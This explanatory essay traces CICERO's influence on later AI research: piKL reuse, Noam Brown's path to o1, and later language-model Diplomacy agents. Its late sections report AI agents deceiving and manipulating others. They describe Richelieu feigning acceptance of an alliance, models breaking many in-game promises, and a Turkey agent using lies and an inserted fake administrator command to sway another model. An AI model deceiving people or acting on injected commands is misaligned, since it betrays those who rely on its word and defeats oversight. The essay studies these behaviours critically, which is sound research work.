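General-purpose chatbots now do much of what CICERO needed special parts for, and some work through a problem at length before they answer. Noam Brown, a member of the CICERO team, later helped build o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Calling CICERO a precursor of today's reasoning models could mean that later developers reused its method, that they carried on an idea behind it, that its researchers took their experience to a new project, or only that the newer systems resemble it. Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the others.

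### Reusing the planning method

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used piKL to improve a language model's answers to questions. Two of the four researchers, Athul Paul Jacob and Gabriele Farina, had also worked on CICERO.

A user can ask a language model to pick the best answer from a list, or show it one answer at a time and ask whether it is correct. The results often conflict. Jacob and colleagues treat the two methods as players in a game, a generator and a discriminator, which both draw on the same model. The generator receives a random instruction to give a correct or an incorrect answer, and picks one from the list. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses what the instruction was. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if wrong.

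The players can score perfectly and still be wrong about the facts. Asked where Barack Obama was born, they could settle on "Nairobi" as the correct answer and "Honolulu" as the incorrect one. Self-play in Diplomacy has a similar weakness, since copies of an agent can settle on conventions that nobody else shares. The remedy is also similar. piKL penalises each player for moving away from an anchor, which here comes from the language model's original probabilities instead of human games. Over many rounds, the policy of a generator told to answer correctly approaches

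$$\pi_G(y) \propto \pi_G^{(1)}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_G(y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\pi_G^{(1)}(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$. $Q_G(y)$ is half the average probability that the discriminator gives to $y$ being correct, because the generator receives this instruction only half the time. CICERO's planner uses the same rule to predict moves.

Suppose the generator at first gives Nairobi a probability of 0.6 and Honolulu 0.4, while the discriminator gives Nairobi a 20% chance of being correct and Honolulu 90%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights are $0.6 \times e^{1} \approx 1.6$ for Nairobi and $0.4 \times e^{4.5} \approx 36.0$ for Honolulu, so the generator now picks Honolulu about 96% of the time. The discriminator adjusts to the generator in the same way.

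The team ran 5,000 rounds per question, which takes about a fifth of a second with four possible answers. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-13B, an early Meta language model with 13 billion parameters:

| Test | Usual ranking | Generator before search | Discriminator before search | Discriminator after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
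| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.9% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 61.4% |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 47.9% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless answers) | 60.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

Before the search, the team rescales the generator's probabilities. This step produces most of the gains on ARC and RACE, including 7.4 of the 9.5 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.0 of the 14.9 on RACE-High. On MMLU, neither the generator nor the discriminator scores above 42% alone, and the search adds about three points. On HHH, the search lowers the discriminator's score, although a different choice of penalties raised the result to 70.6%. On a test of school mathematics, the method scored 23.0%, about the same as the 22.5% from a majority vote among 20 sampled solutions.

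piKL can therefore help a language model without a simulator, because the calculation uses only the model's own probabilities. But the search itself adds just a few points, and the method did not originate with CICERO. Jacob, Farina and others had introduced piKL in 2021 for no-press Diplomacy, so CICERO and "The Consensus Game" both build on that earlier work.

Developers of chat models use a penalty that looks almost identical. They train a model to write answers $y$ that earn a high reward $r$, often learned from people's preferences, and penalise it for drifting away from the model they started with:

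$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ corresponds to $\lambda$. With a single player and fixed rewards, piKL's objective is the same as this one, but the penalties serve different purposes. CICERO's penalty keeps its forecasts close to what people do, while the penalty in chat training mainly stops a model from exploiting errors in the reward, for instance with odd text that happens to score well. The similarity is not evidence that CICERO influenced chat models, because OpenAI researchers used the chat version to fine-tune language models in 2019, two years before the first piKL paper.

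### From poker to o1

The link between CICERO and reasoning models depends mostly on Brown's career and his own account of it. In project after project, he applied the idea that a program can do much better by computing for longer before it acts.

Slides for a Stanford course (2026) trace this idea from poker through Go to reasoning models. In 2015, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University lost to four leading professionals over 80,000 hands. Brown, then a doctoral student there, worked with Tuomas Sandholm on planning during play, and in 2017 their new program beat top players.

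In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, an interview from February 2023, when Brown still worked at Meta, he said that language-model researchers were putting more and more computation into training while the amount used for each answer stayed fixed. He expected "huge, huge gains" from changing this. But the methods that had worked in poker and Go were specific to those games, and he hoped somebody would find a truly general one.

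Brown moved to OpenAI later in 2023 and shares credit for o1. In June 2025 he gave a fuller account in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that in poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy, letting a program think before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. This rough figure comes from a conversation and covers games with very different rules, but his remarks leave little doubt that his work on games shaped his views.

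The interview also gives reasons not to overstate CICERO's influence. In late 2021, a year before Meta announced CICERO, Brown told Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that AI with general human abilities was far away because language models had no general way to reason. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought it might not be that hard to find. Brown did not know then that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already thinking about the problem. In October or November 2023, Brown became convinced that their approach worked.

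CICERO therefore cannot have been the origin of OpenAI's work on reasoning, but Brown may still have influenced the direction of that work. He recalls that many OpenAI researchers were interested in reasoning as a way to get more out of limited training data, and that they argued over how much to invest in it. Brown had seen search transform AI play in several games, so he had good reason to argue for letting models think longer. He plausibly did so, but his interview does not show how much his experience with CICERO, as opposed to poker, affected OpenAI's decisions.

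CICERO and o1 also use extra computation differently. CICERO's search relies on a simulator and a separate value function, and more computation only gives it better estimates for the moves on its short list. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train o1 to reason in text before it answers. This single model can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, so more computation can also lead it to an approach that nobody listed in advance.

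One of the Latent Space hosts mentioned that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did not find Monte Carlo tree search very useful for its reasoning models. Go programs use this method to explore sequences of moves. If DeepSeek's experience is typical, reasoning models draw more on the general idea of devoting computation to each problem than on the search algorithms developed for games.

CICERO could hardly have worked like o1, because its language model was too weak. Brown said the quality of the available language models had held CICERO back. CICERO sometimes denied having written a message that the other player could still see in the chat, and players assumed their opponent was tired or drunk. Brown thinks extra reasoning would have added almost nothing to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Meta had to do the planning outside the language model, whereas o1's developers could train a much more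 capable model to do it.

### Language models as Diplomacy players

Later Diplomacy agents are more direct evidence of whether other researchers continued CICERO's design. In *Richelieu*, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) objected that training the dialogue and planning models separately makes it hard for an agent to keep improving. Their agent, Richelieu, uses one general language model for everything and performed best with GPT-4.

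On each turn, Richelieu prompts its language model in stages to judge who its friends and enemies are, set a goal and compare that goal with similar situations in its memory. The model then negotiates and chooses its orders. Copies of Richelieu fill the memory by playing against one another and rating how well their goals worked out. Guan and colleagues emphasise that this requires no archive of human games, but the prompts include advice from human players, and the underlying model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

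Richelieu's prompts also direct the model to assess whether another player is lying and whether it needs to deceive them, which makes deception an explicit option, unlike in CICERO's design. In one game, Richelieu, playing Germany, flagged England's offer of an alliance as a possible trick. It pretended to accept, kept its unit in Belgium and told France that it wanted to stop fighting. England then attacked Belgium and failed.

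In full-press games between four Richelieus and three CICEROs, each Richelieu won 6.83% of the time and each CICERO won 6.03%. With three Richelieus and four CICEROs, the figures were 6.70% and 6.10%. The paper gives no margins of error, but if each arrangement had the usual 1,000 games, chance would fairly often produce differences this large. It is safer to conclude that the two agents were about equally strong.

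Richelieu's prompts and memory made a much larger difference. With three agents playing against four CICEROs, GPT-4 won 0.4% of the time without any of these additions and 6.7% with all of them. The memory from self-play accounted for 1.5 points of the gain and the negotiation steps for half a point.

*DipLLM* keeps more of Meta's method, although it plays only no-press Diplomacy. An older imitation agent called DipNet plays games to produce training data, and piKL estimates the value of the available actions. The team then trains Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3, to favour the actions that piKL rates highly. After training, DipLLM can choose its moves without any search, so piKL no longer runs during the game.

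DipLLM writes the order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already written, so it does not have to choose among a vast number of combinations in one step. Against six DipNets, the trained model scored 29.4% this way, but 0.8% when it had to write all its orders at once. The team also tried two common training methods in place of learning from piKL's values. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard form of reinforcement learning, reached 23.4%. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between better and worse choices, reached 1.2%.

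In a pool of agents playing without search, DipLLM scored 23.0%, compared with CICERO's 20.8%. It also won more than an equal share of games against six CICEROs that did search. The claim that it needed only 1.5% of CICERO's data is much less certain. The DipLLM team estimated CICERO's data from its GPU use, and the figure covers only DipLLM's fine-tuning, not the data already used to train Llama 3, the model it builds on.

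Just ten rounds of search during play still raised DipLLM's score from 16.7% to 20.2%. The opponent in this test was probably CICERO, as in the table's caption, although the paper's text gives DipNet. DipLLM scored far more than 16.7% against DipNet elsewhere.

*DipLLM* also reports games against general models that had no special training for Diplomacy. DipLLM scored 60.7%, OpenAI's o3-mini 16.3%, DeepSeek-R1 14.6% and GPT-4o 3.7%. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models and GPT-4o is not, so the results suggest that general reasoning helps in Diplomacy. All three scored far below DipLLM, a smaller model that had learned from piKL.

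### Broken promises without special training

*Democratizing Diplomacy* tests language models without training them on the game. Its harness, the software that connects a model to the game, describes the board in text, lists every legal order and passes on messages. Each model also keeps a private diary and rates its relationship with every other player. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Larger models generally did better, but 6% to 14% of orders were invalid.

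Instructions strongly affected how the models played. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, at first told its units to stay where they were in 58.9% of its orders. Prompts that pushed it to attack cut this to 24.1%. The same prompts raised Devstral-Small's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine. An untrained model's passivity or aggression in the game may therefore reflect the prompt more than any settled strategy.

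To measure reliability, the team used GPT-4o to find promises in four models' messages and to judge whether the next orders kept them. Across eight games per model, the share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The rates depended heavily on the type of promise:

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 |
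|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 23.2% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 28.7% | 34.1% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 78.1% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% | 71.8% |

*Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that the models understand the strategic drawbacks of keeping a promise, because they keep promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A model can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires the right order for the right unit. The judge counted failures to act as broken promises, so a model that forgot its promise or made a mistake would look the same as one that betrayed an ally.

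The team checked the judging by comparing three GPT-4o judges on 50 messages. The judges agreed 84% of the time, but they were all versions of the same model and could make the same mistakes. The rates can't be compared with the 0.76% that Wongkamjan and colleagues found for CICERO's messages to humans, because that figure is a share of all messages, most of which may contain no promise, while the new rates are shares of promises only.

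The paper also says that scheming emerges without special training. Scheming requires a plan to deceive, and an order that contradicts a promise does not show that the model had such a plan. The private diaries could provide better evidence, for example if a model planned an attack in its diary and then promised the victim peace.

In a separate experiment, every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the team told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lies improved another player's attitude in 11% of attempts, while appeals to reason had little success. A fake administrator's command inserted into a message worked 31% of the time. The experiment shows that one model can deceive another when told to, but not that it would do so without being told. Mistral-Small was the only target, and other models may be harder to fool.

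One result suggests that conversation can restrain a strong player. OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2 scored about the same in full-press games, but o3 did clearly better when neither could send messages. A gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the models were equally strong. The team thinks o3 builds good relationships and then hesitates to take territory from its friends, but this remains a guess until someone compares how o3 treats friendly and hostile neighbours.

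*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to classify the tactics in players' messages, then examines how those tactics relate to success.

Meta's agents have also influenced human players. In the August 2026 paper by Dharna and colleagues, Zijlstra says Diplodocus "really pushed the skill ceiling" of a form of no-press Diplomacy. When playing Germany, it opened with a strong navy, whereas people usually rely on armies. Zijlstra still avoids the full opening because it commits him too heavily to one alliance. Brown won the 2025 World Diplomacy Championship without using CICERO during play, but he told Latent Space that watching it had given him ideas.

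### Whether later systems replaced CICERO's design

Unlike CICERO, most later agents do not combine a dialogue model with a separate planner. Richelieu plans and negotiates in separate steps, but uses one language model for all of them. DipLLM uses piKL's values for training and does not negotiate. The models in the harness receive a description of the game and a list of legal moves, but no planner's estimate of which move is best.

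Brown now also favours this direction. He told Latent Space that much of the software people build around language models will be "washed away by scale". He used to think that an agent needed explicit models of the other players, like CICERO's, but now thinks that capable language models learn to understand other agents on their own.

This does not mean that the newer agents play full-press Diplomacy better than CICERO, because Richelieu, DipLLM and the models in the harness played against other programs in these experiments, whereas CICERO did well against people. Brown said in June 2025 that, as he understood it, the leading language models did not yet play Diplomacy very well. Models have improved greatly since then, so his remark is a poor guide to how well the best ones could play now.

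A fair comparison would also need to account for computing time. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argues that a single benchmark score doesn't show how much a model's abilities depend on the computation it uses. He proposes measuring performance at several levels of computation and updating AI developers' safety frameworks to account for heavy use of it. For example, DipLLM's lead over CICERO without search is weak evidence of how it would compare with the full system, which Meta ran on 56 graphics processors.

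Replacing CICERO's design may also reduce safety. Brown recalled that many safety researchers contacted him after CICERO's release because they liked how its intents made it controllable. These researchers were probably more favourable than the field as a whole, given the public criticism. But they had a point, since a reasoning model's written thoughts do not necessarily determine its actions the way CICERO's intents determined what its dialogue model was meant to say.

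CICERO was an advance in playing Diplomacy with conversation, but the case for calling it an advance in planning more generally is weaker. piKL, the part that other researchers clearly reused, came before CICERO, and later agents did not need its way of connecting a planner to a dialogue model. OpenAI was also working on reasoning before CICERO was finished, and o1 would probably have appeared without CICERO. Critics who worry about strategic AI have a stronger case if they look at the longer line of research that CICERO belongs to, from poker onwards, in which programs became much stronger by planning as they played.
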